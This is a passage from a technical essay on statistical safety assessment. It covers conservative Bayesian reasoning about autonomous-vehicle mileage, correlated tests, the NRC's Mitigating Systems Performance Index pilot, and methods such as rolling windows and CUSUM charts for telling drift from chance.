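In Zhao and colleagues' example, the claim is that the cars are as safe as human drivers, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The manufacturer aimed to make them a hundred times safer, so ε is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the assessor is 90% confident that it succeeded. The odds start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so the clean record has to be 19/9, or 2.1, times as probable at rate ε as at rate p. That takes ln(19/9)/(p − ε), or 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who is only 10% confident starts at odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles.

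The required mileage is lower only because of the assessor's initial confidence. At 50% confidence, the formula gives 273 million miles, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's calculation, and at 95% it gives zero. A reviewer should therefore examine the evidence for the 90% at least as closely as the mileage. No amount of driving can support a bound below ε, because the assessor has not said how probable rates below ε are.

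With the same 90% confidence, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The worst prior now moves θ from ε down to the floor, where a death is almost impossible, so the death counts heavily against the possibility that the car is good. The floor made no difference before any death was recorded, but it now affects the requirement. If the assessor could justify a floor of 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻¹⁵, about 920 million miles would be enough.

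The worst prior also depends on which quantity is being calculated. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the prior that is worst for one quantity to calculate another gives results that are too optimistic. After a billion miles without a death, the two-point prior above would give an expected death rate of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the true worst case with the same beliefs is 1.48 × 10⁻¹⁰. Denney and Pai's software uses expected values, so the bow tie calculation would need the worst case for those.

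### More detailed beliefs and shorter claims

Two statements only crudely summarise what an assessor knows. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) lets the assessor divide the possible failure probabilities into any number of ranges and give each range a probability. Each prior that fits these probabilities gives a separate inference problem. The conservative assessment is the lowest probability, across all these problems, that the software will handle its next m demands without failing.

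In one example, a flat prior makes it 99% probable that the next 46 demands will succeed after 4,602 successes in a row. Suppose the assessor keeps only the probabilities which that prior gives to three ranges of the failure probability, namely up to 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. Under the worst prior consistent with those probabilities, the same claim needs 46,861 successes. If one demand fails, the required totals become 9,229 for the flat prior and 52,320 for the worst one. The tenfold gap in the failure-free case shows how much the flat prior's conclusion depended on its shape within the ranges, which nobody had supported with evidence. The gap closes as the assessor justifies probabilities for finer ranges.

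Coarse ranges can even make a claim impossible to support. If the middle range extended beyond about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, one failure would make 99% unattainable, however many successes were recorded. Under the worst prior, the failure rules out the lowest range, and the best value still possible is the top of the middle range.

A claim about the next few demands is still more modest than a claim about a lifetime rate, and operators can use this. In their 2026 paper on data fidelity, Salako and Muhammad describe "confidence bootstrapping", a proposal by Bishop and colleagues. The evidence already supports a conservative prediction for a small fleet over a limited period, so a manufacturer begins with that deployment. If the fleet operates safely, the new evidence supports a prediction for a larger fleet or a longer period.

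### Tests that may not be independent

A record without failures is weaker evidence of reliability if the results of successive tests depend on each other. Salako and Zhao allow for this with a model that has two unknowns, the failure probability x and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another. The tests are independent if λ equals x, but if λ is larger, both failures and successes cluster. If λ = 1, every later result matches the first, so software that fails on one demand in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing a test campaign of any length.

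In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who is 75% confident that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵ and wants to claim that it is at most 10⁻⁴. The table shows the worst-case confidence in this claim if the tests are independent, and if the assessor gives a 5% probability to positive dependence between them.

| Tests without failure | Confidence, tests independent | Confidence, 5% doubt |
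|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 35,000 | 98.6% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |

Confidence falls because the record becomes implausibly good. Software that fails once in 100,000 demands would very probably have failed at least once in 300,000 tests. A long record without failures looks more like the result of tests that could not fail, perhaps because they were too easy or because the checking program missed failures.

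If the software might have no faults at all, that could explain a record without failures, so confidence does not collapse, but it still has an upper limit. For an assessor who is 70% confident that the software has no faults and 5% confident in positive dependence, the limit is about 93%. Some failures can eventually help, because an isolated failure followed by successes shows that results don't simply repeat. Salako and Zhao find that confidence can then approach certainty, though each failure greatly increases the testing required, and consecutive failures increase it more than isolated ones.

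The collapse depends on putting the whole 5% on the most damaging kind of dependence, so it is a warning about the worst case rather than a forecast. An assessor can respond by checking that the tests can fail, for instance by planting known faults and seeing whether the checking program catches them.

### Evidence gathered before a software change

Few manufacturers would keep one software version for 275 million miles. Zhao and colleagues ask how much a record from version A supports claims about version B when B replaces it. The assessor adds one more belief, a confidence φ that B's death rate is no higher than A's.

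Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for the claim of human-level safety in the earlier example. The further miles that version B must drive without a death are as follows:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles for B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The last figure exceeds the 69 million miles that A needed, but the comparison is misleading because the calculation for A started with 90% confidence that A had met its engineering goal. For B, the assessor believes only indirectly that it is probably no worse than A. If independent evidence also directly supported 90% confidence in B, the assessor could state that belief and would need fewer miles.

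A longer record for A reduces the requirement for B only up to a point. Beyond that point the requirement rises again because, under the worst prior, the explanation for such a good record is that A is nearly perfect and B is the worse version.

The same calculation applies when an unchanged system moves to a new city. It helps little when an operator relaxes perception failover, because we should expect the looser setting to perform worse.

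A similar problem arises when engineers fix a fault after a failure and want to start a new count. Salako and Muhammad cite 1997 work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more conservative to keep the old record, including the failure, and assume the fix changed nothing.

### Counting barrier failures instead of accidents

The alternative is to count frequent events and calculate the accident rate from them. At the baseline values inferred for the taxiing example, 10,000 operations would produce about 500 cases of obscured markings and 40 exceeded offsets, but only 0.16 overruns.

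Suppose an operator counts 40 exceeded offsets. The 95% upper limit on their probability is then 0.0052 per operation. Emergency braking would be needed only those 40 times in service, too few to measure a failure probability of 0.004, but engineers can test it deliberately. If it works in all 750 tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure probability is about 0.004. Multiplying the two limits gives an overrun probability of at most 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, with at least 90% confidence that both limits hold. To reach the same limit at 90% confidence by counting overruns, the operator would need about 110,000 taxi operations without one, roughly 100,000 more than with the model and the 750 braking tests.

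The saving is real only if the tests resemble the moments when the aircraft needs its brakes. In the earlier heavy-rain example, tests spread over all conditions would make the limit almost three times too low.

Frequent events are also poor evidence when no model connects them to accidents. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) analysed 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, the occasions when a human driver took over. They think forecasts of disengagements could help in planning tests, but warn against treating a falling rate as proof that the cars are safer, because drivers may trust the automation more as it improves and intervene less readily when they should.

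They add that a backup system's chance of success depends on the mix of situations the main system leaves to it. A better neural network on the aircraft might handle all the easy cases of faint markings and leave only the hard ones to perception failover. The measured integrity of that barrier would then fall, even though the barrier was unchanged and the overrun risk might well have gone down. Engineers who improve one part of the system therefore can't keep the old failure probabilities for the parts that back it up.

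### Doubt about the model itself

The main objection to calculating accident rates from barriers is that it moves the uncertainty into the model's structure. Suppose the model omits a hydraulic leak that both pushes the aircraft off its line and disables its brakes, and that this happens once in 100,000 operations. Including it would add 10⁻⁵ to the overrun probability, more than half of the modelled 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. The chance of seeing it in 10,000 operations is only about 10%. Such an omitted path is about as rare as the accident, so we would not expect to see it much sooner than the accident itself.

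A record without overruns does limit how wrong the model can be, and conservative Bayesian inference can put a number on this. Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the modelled probability is a true upper limit, with no restriction on how high the probability may be otherwise. Zhao and colleagues give a formula for the worst-case expected rate under such beliefs. After 10,000 operations without an overrun, it gives these values:

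| Modelled overrun probability | Worst case, 90% confidence in the model | Worst case, 99% confidence in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.64 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |

A 10% doubt about the model adds only a quarter to the risk for the less demanding figure, but for the target of one in a million it raises the expected rate to nearly five times the target. The objection is therefore serious mainly for strict claims. To support a strict claim, an operator needs a much longer clean record or much better grounds for trusting the model, such as an independent search for common causes.

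### When errors cancel from a relative risk

Denney and Pai respond to doubts about absolute probabilities by relying on the risk ratio, in which some errors cancel. An error cancels completely only if it multiplies the probability of every path by the same factor and that factor does not change.

The earlier common-cause example, in which faults in a shared position sensor disable two barriers at once, shows how much each condition matters. After the published update to E2 and B4, the model gives a ratio of 1.49, while the true ratio, with the sensor fault included, is 1.42. The model's absolute risk is wrong by almost half, but its ratio is off by only 5% because the fault lies on the path that already dominates the risk and the fault's rate has stayed constant.

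If the sensor ages and the fault becomes three times as frequent, the true ratio is 2.7, but the model still gives 1.49.

Practical drift makes this second situation likely. The pressure that leads staff to relax perception failover may also lead them to brake later and postpone a sensor check. Barriers that were nearly independent at approval can then start to fail together. The error from assuming independence grows during the period that the ratio is supposed to be used to monitor.

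Waymo's comparison with human drivers is also a relative measure, but one error in it would not cancel without a correction. US police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes, whereas Waymo must report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury. The company raises the human benchmark to compensate. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

Even an exact ratio can't show that a system meets its target, because that also depends on the absolute probability at the baseline.

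## How has a nuclear regulator used the same method?

In 2002, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began testing an index that works much like Denney and Pai's framework. Operators count component failures, update the failure probabilities with Bayes' rule, and calculate how much the risk of core damage, an accident in which a reactor's fuel overheats, has changed from a baseline. This risk is expressed as the core damage frequency, a calculated rate per year. NRC's *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results* (2005) explains the method and the problems that came up in a trial at 20 reactor units.

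The index covers equipment that keeps a disturbance from turning into core damage, such as emergency generators and cooling pumps. In a bow tie, these would be barriers. The NRC's older indicators measured how much of the time such equipment was unavailable, but not how likely it was to fail when needed. Most of their thresholds were also the same for every plant, even though a pump that is vital at one plant may hardly matter at another.

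### Weighting each failure by its importance

Each plant has a risk model that calculates core damage frequency from the probabilities of initiating events and component failures. To avoid rerunning the whole model every quarter, analysts take importance measures from it once and reuse them.

The Birnbaum importance of a component, B, is the core damage frequency if the component is certain to fail, minus the frequency if it can never fail. The Fussell-Vesely importance, FV, is the share of the core damage frequency that comes from accident sequences in which the component fails. If the model gives the component a failure probability qₘ, those sequences contribute B × qₘ per year. Dividing by the total frequency, CDF, gives FV = Bqₘ/CDF, and therefore

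B = CDF × FV / qₘ

All three quantities on the right must come from the same calculation, or B will be wrong.

Two components can have similar Fussell-Vesely importances but very different Birnbaum importances. In the taxiing example, with the inferred baseline values, emergency braking has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 1, because no overrun happens unless it fails, and perception failover has 0.94. But their Birnbaum importances are 0.0040 and 0.00006 per operation, so losing one percentage point of integrity in emergency braking adds 67 times as much risk as losing one in perception failover.

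The index for a system adds up the weighted changes:

index = Σ B(q − q₀) + Σ B(u − u₀)

The first sum is over components, where q is the current estimate of a component's failure probability and q₀ is its baseline. For equipment that has to start and then keep running, q combines the probability of failing to start with the product of the hourly failure rate and the required running time. The second sum is over trains, the parallel sets of equipment within a system, and u is the share of time a train is out of service. Counting both matters because too little maintenance causes failures and too much keeps equipment out of service.

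A system is rated Green if its increase in risk is below 10⁻⁶ per year, White if it is from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, and Yellow or Red if it is higher. These limits apply to the absolute increase in risk. A model that overstates every accident sequence by a factor of two therefore doubles the index, but would leave Denney and Pai's risk ratio unchanged.

### A worked example with two generators

The plant in the following example is invented, but its baseline and prior are the ones the NRC proposed for the failure of emergency diesel generators to start. The baseline is 0.005 failures per demand, and the prior is Beta(0.492, 97.9), where the first parameter represents failures.

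Suppose the plant has two generators and tests each one monthly, which gives 72 demands in three years. The core damage frequency is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, each generator's failure to start has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.02, and the risk model also uses a failure probability of 0.005. The Birnbaum importance of each generator is then 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.02/0.005, or 8 × 10⁻⁵ per year.

With two failures, the estimated failure probability is (0.492 + 2)/(0.492 + 97.9 + 72), or 0.0146, which is 0.0096 above the baseline. The plant pools the counts, so the increase applies to both generators. The core damage frequency therefore rises by 2 × 8 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.0096, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year.

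| Failures in 72 demands | Estimated failure probability | Change in core damage frequency per year | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0029 | −3.4 × 10⁻⁷ | Green |
| 1 | 0.0088 | +6.0 × 10⁻⁷ | Green |
| 2 | 0.0146 | +1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | White |
| 3 | 0.0205 | +2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | White |

The table leaves out other ways the generators can fail and the time they spend under repair. At this plant, two failures are enough for a White rating even though total risk has risen by only 8%.

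### The constrained noninformative prior

The example uses a constrained noninformative prior. Atwood (1994) derived this prior in *Constrained Noninformative Priors* for cases where analysts have a rough idea of the average failure probability and little else. The Jeffreys prior has a mean of one half, and Atwood calls it ridiculous to assume that safety equipment fails half the time.

Atwood replaces the failure probability p with arcsin √p, a scale on which estimates are about equally precise whatever the value of p. A flat distribution on that scale is the Jeffreys prior. He instead chooses a mean for p and takes the flattest distribution on that scale with that mean, using entropy to measure flatness. The result is not quite a beta distribution, so he tabulates beta distributions with the same mean and variance. For small means, the first beta parameter is close to 0.5, so the prior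 acts like half a failure in however many trials give the chosen mean, which is about 98 for the generators.

Atwood's data show why the prior's mean matters. In 1993, a type of standby cooling system at US reactors faced two unplanned demands and was available for both. With the Jeffreys prior, the estimated probability of finding it out of service for maintenance would be 17%. Over all seven years, it was out for maintenance on one of 63 demands, and a constrained prior with that rate as its mean would give an estimate of 1.5%.

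NRC's method uses the latest 12 quarters of data and starts from the same prior every time. The stated reason is that failure probabilities can change, so old data should not accumulate. Reusing the previous posterior as the prior would also count each failure up to 12 times, because successive windows share 11 of their 12 quarters. However, a failure drops out of the rolling window after three years, and the index can then improve without any change at the plant.

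Although the prior contains only half a failure, it can resist new evidence strongly. Kelly, Youngblood and Vedros (2010), in *Minimally Informative Prior Distributions for PSA*, consider a pump with a prior mean of 0.001 and 50 new demands. They compare the constrained prior with several others, including a mixture prior. The mixture gives a 99% probability that the pump is in a normal state and a 1% probability that it is in a degraded one, with a mean failure probability of 0.01. These are the estimates that follow from their priors:

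| Failures in 50 demands | Observed rate | Constrained prior | Mixture prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.0027 | 0.0031 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.0064 | 0.015 | 0.069 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.019 | 0.058 | 0.21 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.046 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

With the constrained prior, a pump that fails on half its demands still gets an estimated failure probability below 5%, because the prior puts almost no weight on values above 1%. The estimate from the mixture prior rises faster because a few failures make the degraded state much more probable. After three failures, the probability of that state has risen from 1% to 57%.

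Kelly and colleagues also tested a prior they call robust, which has much heavier tails. It moderates the estimate with at most one failure, but with two or more, the data dominate. The mixture would suit the index well, and NRC thought it could greatly reduce the need for some of the corrections described below. But it needs five parameters for each type of failure, and NRC had not worked out their values.

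### The pilot at 20 reactor units

Operators of 20 units collected data for the pilot from September 2002 to February 2003. They sent NRC monthly spreadsheets starting in October, and most sent the last one in March. NRC then spent about six months on its main analysis. The pilot covered 100 systems, with five index values per unit. NRC also compared the index with its older indicators and inspection findings for all 77 component failures that the operators reported. Those failures came from three years of plant records because six months would have yielded too few.

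The checks found counting mistakes similar to the one in the published taxiing example. Some operators added up the demands on several components and then entered the total for each component, so the spreadsheet added them again. One plant appeared to have reported the same failure in every quarter, so it was counted 12 times. Another seemed to have filed the same generator failures under two headings. Operators corrected most of these errors by March 2003.

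Such mistakes can change a system's colour. If the invented plant entered 72 demands for each generator, for a total of 144, two failures would add only 8.4 × 10⁻⁷, and the system would be Green instead of White. If it entered one failure 12 times, the increase would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is Yellow.

The baseline was a bigger problem. The draft guidance was supposed to use failure rates from 1995 to 1997, when NRC considered the industry's performance acceptable, but many of the rates came from the 1970s and 1980s, when equipment failed more often. From those rates, NRC would have expected 177 failures at the pilot plants in the three years to June 2002, but there were only 72. Against that baseline, a plant could get considerably worse and still look better than average. NRC proposed rates from 1999 to 2001 instead, which predicted 84 failures.

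NRC then recalculated the index with its own risk models. For values above 10⁻⁷, the two sets of results generally agreed within a factor of three, and the colours were comparable. The plants' models gave positive values for 39 of the 100 systems, and NRC's gave 37.

This agreement is weaker evidence because NRC had revised its models during the pilot to resolve differences from the plants' models. Before the revision, the two sides mostly agreed on total core damage frequency within a factor of two or three, but they often disagreed widely on how much the failure of an individual component mattered. Some of the revised models also contained assumptions, chosen to match the plants, that NRC's own guidelines would not have allowed. A factor of three is also large enough to put the same system above the White threshold in one model and below it in the other.

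### Indicators that one failure could trip

In 17% of the pilot systems, at least one type of component was so important that a single failure above the expected number could turn the system White. The share rose to 24% when the NRC included common-cause failures. These indicators were called invalid in the pilot because one failure in three years is weak evidence that anything has changed.

At the invented plant, two generators that fail at the baseline rate have a 30% chance of at least one failure in 72 demands and a 5% chance of at least two. If one failure were enough for White, about 30% of plants with normal generators would be falsely rated White on these counts alone.

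NRC's proposed remedy was the "frontstop", a cap of 5 × 10⁻⁷ on the contribution of the single most significant failure. In one of its examples, an auxiliary feedwater pump's failure to start adds 4 × 10⁻⁶ to the index, and time out of service adds 3 × 10⁻⁷. The total of 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ would make the system White, but the cap reduces it to 8 × 10⁻⁷ and the system stays Green. If the pump fails to start again, the second failure counts in full and the system turns White.

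The cap is half the White threshold, so two significant failures will usually push the index over that threshold. The cap also matches an existing NRC guideline for a small risk increase when a plant permanently changes its rules on equipment outages. If a system is White even with the cap, the index returns to its uncapped value. The cap also does not apply if the uncapped value has reached 10⁻⁵.

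A capped index no longer estimates the change in risk. The pump's failure still raises the estimated core damage frequency by 4 × 10⁻⁶, and the cap only stops that estimate from triggering a response by itself. An operator who adopts such a rule should report both the capped and uncapped values.

### Indicators that needed dozens of failures

About 11% of systems had the opposite problem, because every type of component in them would have needed more than 20 failures in three years to reach White. These systems were often highly redundant, so losing one pump added little risk. But NRC argued that so many failures could point to a problem, such as poor maintenance, that also affects other equipment and that the risk model does not include.

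NRC therefore proposed a "backstop", a number of failures that turns a system White regardless of the index value. To set it, NRC divided each of 2,388 plant-specific estimates of failure probabilities and rates by the industry average. Only 30, or 1.3%, were more than five times the average, and NRC treated these as degraded. The backstop is the smallest number of failures that meets two conditions. The probability of a false alarm must be no more than 1%, and no more than 5% of all alarms may be false. The second condition was always stricter.

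For the pilot plants, the result was close to a straight line:

backstop = 4.65 × expected failures in three years + 4.2

A plant with 0.6 expected generator failures would have a backstop of seven. NRC also worked out a short-term version that would trigger a response after four failures in two quarters. This would catch a sudden cluster, but NRC left it as an option for later.

Including common-cause failures in the importance measures made many indicators more sensitive. In one highly redundant system, the number of failures needed to reach White fell from more than 30 to five or six. The share of systems in which the backstop would act before the index for every type of component fell from 33% to 20%.

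### Several components getting worse together

The index adds the effects of separate changes, which works when the changes are small. But if two components in the same accident sequence get worse, their failure probabilities multiply, so the sum leaves out part of the increase.

In Denney and Pai's last example, obscured markings, perception failover and emergency braking all get worse. The full calculation raises the overrun risk to 15 times the baseline, while adding the three separate effects gives only about ten times.

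This gap is common with redundant components, because pooled counts raise the failure probabilities of all the components at once. In the invented plant, two failures raise each generator's estimated failure probability by a factor of 2.9. The probability that both generators fail independently then rises by a factor of 8.6, but the linear formula gives a factor of 4.9.

The NRC expected the error to be small most of the time because several components rarely change greatly at once. It suggested adding second-order terms to the formula, though these would need many more parameters. The assumption that large simultaneous changes are rare is harder to defend under practical drift, which can weaken several barriers at once.

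### Which repairs survived, and where the index stands in 2026

The working index appears to include both the frontstop and the backstop. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry body that publishes the guidance, listed "component performance limits" as a separate calculation in its final draft (NEI, 2005), which is consistent with the backstop. By 2007, at least one plant was applying the frontstop's risk cap in its reports, and in 2009 NEI reworded what seems to be the cap's 10⁻⁵ condition. It is less clear whether the index also includes the corrections for common-cause failures and for several components getting worse together.

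The current edition of the guidance has applied since January 2025, according to NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance*. *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (Benney (2026)) records that NEI, an industry group, submitted a paper in April that recommended eliminating the index. NRC acknowledged receiving the paper. NRC had earlier planned a comprehensive review of its indicators but now considers them case by case. The status of NEI's papers was still on the agenda of a July meeting (NRC (2026)).

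The decision also affects what inspectors need to cover. The index does not cover simultaneous failures, problems that routine tests cannot reveal, or most failures of passive parts such as pipes, so inspectors have to assess these. But NRC is scaling back its inspections. Benney reports that it has moved two team inspections to a three-year cycle and taken two members off one of the teams. NRC argues that the plants' improved performance justifies a lighter regulatory burden. If NRC also drops the index, it will have less information from both the index and inspections.

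### Lower failure rates and higher risk at Leibstadt

Swiss rules require nuclear plants to update their component failure rates with Bayes' rule. At the Leibstadt plant, most industry priors are lognormal distributions, which have no simple updating formula, so analysts had to calculate the posteriors numerically. *Simple Bayesian Updating by Cross-Entropy Minimization* (Kasperek, 2026) replaces each lognormal prior with the gamma distribution that has the same mean and loses the least information, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Updating then only requires adding the new failure count and exposure time to the gamma distribution's parameters.

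An older shortcut matches the mean and variance instead, which can distort the prior badly. For a lognormal prior whose 95th percentile is ten times its median, Kasperek's simplest formula gives a gamma distribution equivalent to about half a failure, almost the same as the constrained noninformative prior. Matching the variance gives one equivalent to only a sixth of a failure and, for the same mean, a third as much exposure time, so new data would move the estimate much more.

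Kasperek recalculated the plant's whole component database both ways, using the same operating record. With the new method, the mean failure rates were 2.5% lower on average, but the core damage frequency was 3.7% higher. About 5% of the failure rates fell by more than 60%, and another 5% rose by more than 45%. Kasperek thinks the risk probably rose because the rates of the most important components increased slightly.

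This can happen because components differ in Birnbaum importance. A large fall in a minor valve's failure rate may reduce risk by less than a slight rise in a vital pump's failure rate increases it. The average failure rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a system has become safer.

The data were the same, so none of the 3.7% reflects a change at the plant. Part of it came from a different way of dividing industry failure rates among smaller components, and the rest came from the new updating method. At the invented plant above, a 3.7% rise would be 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ per year, about three-quarters of the way to the White threshold. An operator who changes the calculation method should therefore recalculate the baseline too.

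### What carries over to learned components

The taxiing aircraft would have both faults that NRC found in its indicators. Suppose the failure probability of emergency braking comes from one failure in 250 tests. In 1,000 taxi operations, the brakes should face about four demands. A single failure among them would raise the estimate from 0.004 to 2/254, or 0.0079, nearly doubling the calculated overrun risk. Perception failover would face about 50 demands in the same period. Starting from eight failures in 32 tests, it would have to fail 35 times before the calculated risk doubled. The operator would need something like a frontstop for the brakes and a backstop for perception failover.

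Routine testing could also be partly adapted for aircraft. A nuclear plant tests its generators on a schedule, so it doesn't have to wait for a power cut to learn whether they start. An aircraft operator could regularly show the system images of obscured markings and check whether the neural network disengages. This would provide many more demands, but only for the kinds of obscured markings that engineers thought to include.

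The industry baseline is much harder to reproduce for a neural network. NRC could draw on a database covering 103 plants with similar pumps, valves and generators. Their performance was also fairly steady, and only one of the 16 types of failure that NRC checked for trends from 1997 to 2002 showed a significant change. A neural network can change with every round of training, and then the old counts describe a different component. A large fleet running one version would supply plenty of demands, but its aircraft would all share the same learned weaknesses, so their record could not show how much failure rates normally vary between designs. NRC needed that information to decide that five times the average was abnormal.

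Without pooled data, engineers would have to choose the mean of a constrained noninformative prior from tests or judgement, and the word "noninformative" could give them false confidence. Suppose they choose 0.001 for a component that fails on one demand in 100. After one failure in 100 demands, the estimate would be 0.0025, still only a quarter of the true rate, because a prior with that mean has as much weight as about 500 demands.

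## How can drift be told from chance?

Four failures in ten demands could mean that perception failover has become less reliable, or they could be due to chance. Denney and Pai offer two signals of a lasting change, a breached safety indicator and a rising trend in the risk ratio. Neither separates drift from chance very well in the form they describe, because an unchanged barrier breaches the indicator almost half the time and the risk ratio can climb steadily while the true risk stays the same. Other methods do better, but they usually need far more than ten demands.

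### At most two failures in ten

Denney and Pai derive the indicator's limit from the barrier's prior, Beta(24, 8), which has a mean of 0.75. Adding one standard deviation gives 0.8254. They treat any integrity from 0.8254 to 1 as a conservative sign that the barrier performs at least as well as the safety case assumed, and they then allow two failures in ten. But two failures in ten is a success rate of 0.8, which is below that range. Staying within it would take at least nine successes in ten.

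If the integrity is still 0.75, the probability of k failures in ten demands is

C(10, k) × 0.25ᵏ × 0.75¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k demands out of ten. The probabilities of zero, one and two failures are 0.056, 0.188 and 0.282, which add up to 0.526. The unchanged barrier therefore breaches the limit 47% of the time. Four or more failures, as in the published example, occur by chance in 22% of such samples. An operator who checked five batches of ten demands would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one breach.

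More data would make false alarms more frequent, because the limit of 20% is below the baseline failure rate. A barrier with an integrity of 0.75 fails on 25% of demands. The table compares this limit with a looser one of 32%, about halfway between the baseline and the 40% failure rate of a barrier with an integrity of 0.6. A false alarm occurs when a barrier breaches the limit although its integrity is still 0.75. A missed fall occurs when the integrity has dropped to 0.6 but the barrier does not breach the limit.

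| Demands | False alarms, 20% limit | Missed falls, 20% limit | False alarms, 32% limit | Missed falls, 32% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | 17% | 22% | 38% |
| 25 | 62% | 3% | 15% | 27% |
| 50 | 74% | 0.2% | 10% | 16% |
| 100 | 85% | under 0.1% | 4.5% | 6% |
| 200 | 94% | under 0.1% | 1% | 1% |

With the looser limit, both errors shrink as the sample grows, and 100 demands are enough for a fairly reliable check. If obscured markings are the barrier's only trigger and occur in 5% of operations, observing 100 demands takes about 2,000 taxi operations in the wet, dim context.

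The indicator would be far too sensitive if it counted ten demands on the barrier, but the published version counts ten taxi operations, which makes it almost useless. If each operation has a 5% chance of obscured markings, the barrier will usually face no demand in a batch of ten. An unchanged barrier would breach the limit in about one in 5,000 batches, and even a barrier that never worked would breach it in only 1% of them.

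### A trend in the risk ratio

For the second signal, Denney and Pai suggest recalculating the risk ratio at intervals and fitting a straight line to the results. The sign of the slope would show whether risk is rising or falling, and its size how fast. They expect this to be a powerful indicator of practical drift, the gradual departure from the approved design.

An ordinary test of the slope assumes that chance affects each point separately, but successive posteriors share most of their data. The estimate after 100 demands includes the 90 demands behind the previous estimate, so a chance excess or shortage of failures in one batch affects every later point. If the true failure probability is constant, the correlation between the estimates after m and n demands is √(m/n), or 0.95 in this case.

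Suppose perception failover has a true failure probability that stays at 25% over six batches of 20 demands, and it fails twice in the first batch and five times in each of the others. The chance of two or fewer failures in the first batch is 9%. Starting from the Beta(24, 8) prior, the estimated failure probability drops to 0.192 after the first batch, then rises slightly with each later batch, reaching 0.230 after the sixth. If nothing else changes, the risk ratio rises from 0.78 after the first batch to 0.93 after the sixth.

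An ordinary regression test on these six points gives a p-value of about 0.003, which supposedly means that a slope this clear would occur by chance only three times in 1,000. But a trend test on the six separate batch counts gives 0.34, so there is no real evidence of a trend. The risk ratio rises only because the lucky first batch has less and less effect on it.

An operator should test for a trend in the separate counts and use the combined posterior only to estimate the level of risk. Idaho National Laboratory's *Overview and Reference* (2016), a guide to nuclear reliability trends, tests for trends this way. It calculates each year's uncertainty interval from that year's data and a fairly flat prior. The intervals are wide, especially in years without failures, but chance variation in one year does not affect the next year's estimate.

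### Rolling windows and discounted data

Pooling all the data can also hide a real change. Suppose a barrier succeeds on 990 of its first 1,000 demands and then on only 95 of the next 100. Its observed failure rate has risen from 1% to 5%, but the combined record has 15 failures in 1,100 demands, so the estimate rises only to 1.4%. The new data are stronger evidence of a change than this small rise suggests, because at a constant rate of 1%, the probability of five or more failures in 100 demands would be about one in 300.

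A rolling window uses only the latest w demands:

estimated failure rate = failures in the last w demands / w

With a window of w = 100 demands, the estimate after the change is the full 5%. NRC's 12-quarter window works the same way, but its length is set in time. A shorter window reacts faster but gives more false alarms. Even if the rate had stayed at 1%, about 8% of 100-demand windows would contain three or more failures.

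Discounting lets old data fade instead of dropping out all at once. Before each new result, the analyst multiplies both parameters of the beta distribution by a factor δ slightly below one, and then adds the result:

a ← δa + y, b ← δb + x

Here y is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure, and x is 1 after a failure and 0 after a success. With δ = 0.99, a result loses half its weight after 69 demands. In the example, 100 demands after the change, the earlier record has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37, and the new data have the remaining 0.63. If the barrier now fails at a steady 5%, the estimate is about 3.5% at that point.

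With this rule, data lose weight only when new demands arrive, so the estimate for a barrier that nobody has needed for a year stays as certain as it was a year ago. Herd and Heinemann suggest discounting by time instead, which makes an estimate less certain when no new evidence comes in.

Both methods limit how much evidence the estimate can accumulate. With a discount of 0.99 per demand, the estimate never carries more weight than about 100 demands, however long the barrier is in service. That is tolerable for perception failover, which fails often, but too little to confirm a failure probability of 0.004 for emergency braking. Emergency braking is also needed only about four times in 1,000 taxi operations, so even a window of 100 demands would cover some 25,000 operations, and the setting may change more than once in that time.

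### Sequential tests

An operator who runs a new test at the 5% significance level every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the monthly data are independent and nothing changes. Sequential tests avoid this problem because they are designed for repeated looks at the data.

A common one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart. The version for successes and failures is the Bernoulli CUSUM, which *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) presents as a way to find out whether a hospital's rate of bad outcomes has risen. The analyst chooses the acceptable failure probability q₀ and a worse one q₁ that the chart should detect. The score S starts at zero and changes after each demand:

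S ← max(0, S + w)

where w is ln(q₁/q₀) after a failure and ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)) after a success. An alarm sounds when S reaches a limit h.

For a rise in failure probability from 1% to 5%, each failure adds 1.61 to the score and each success subtracts 0.041, so about 39 successes cancel one failure. The score cannot drop below zero, so a long good record does not delay the alarm. With an alarm threshold of h = 4, three failures within 23 demands trigger the alarm. If the barrier fails on every twentieth demand, the alarm comes at the fourth failure, on demand 80.

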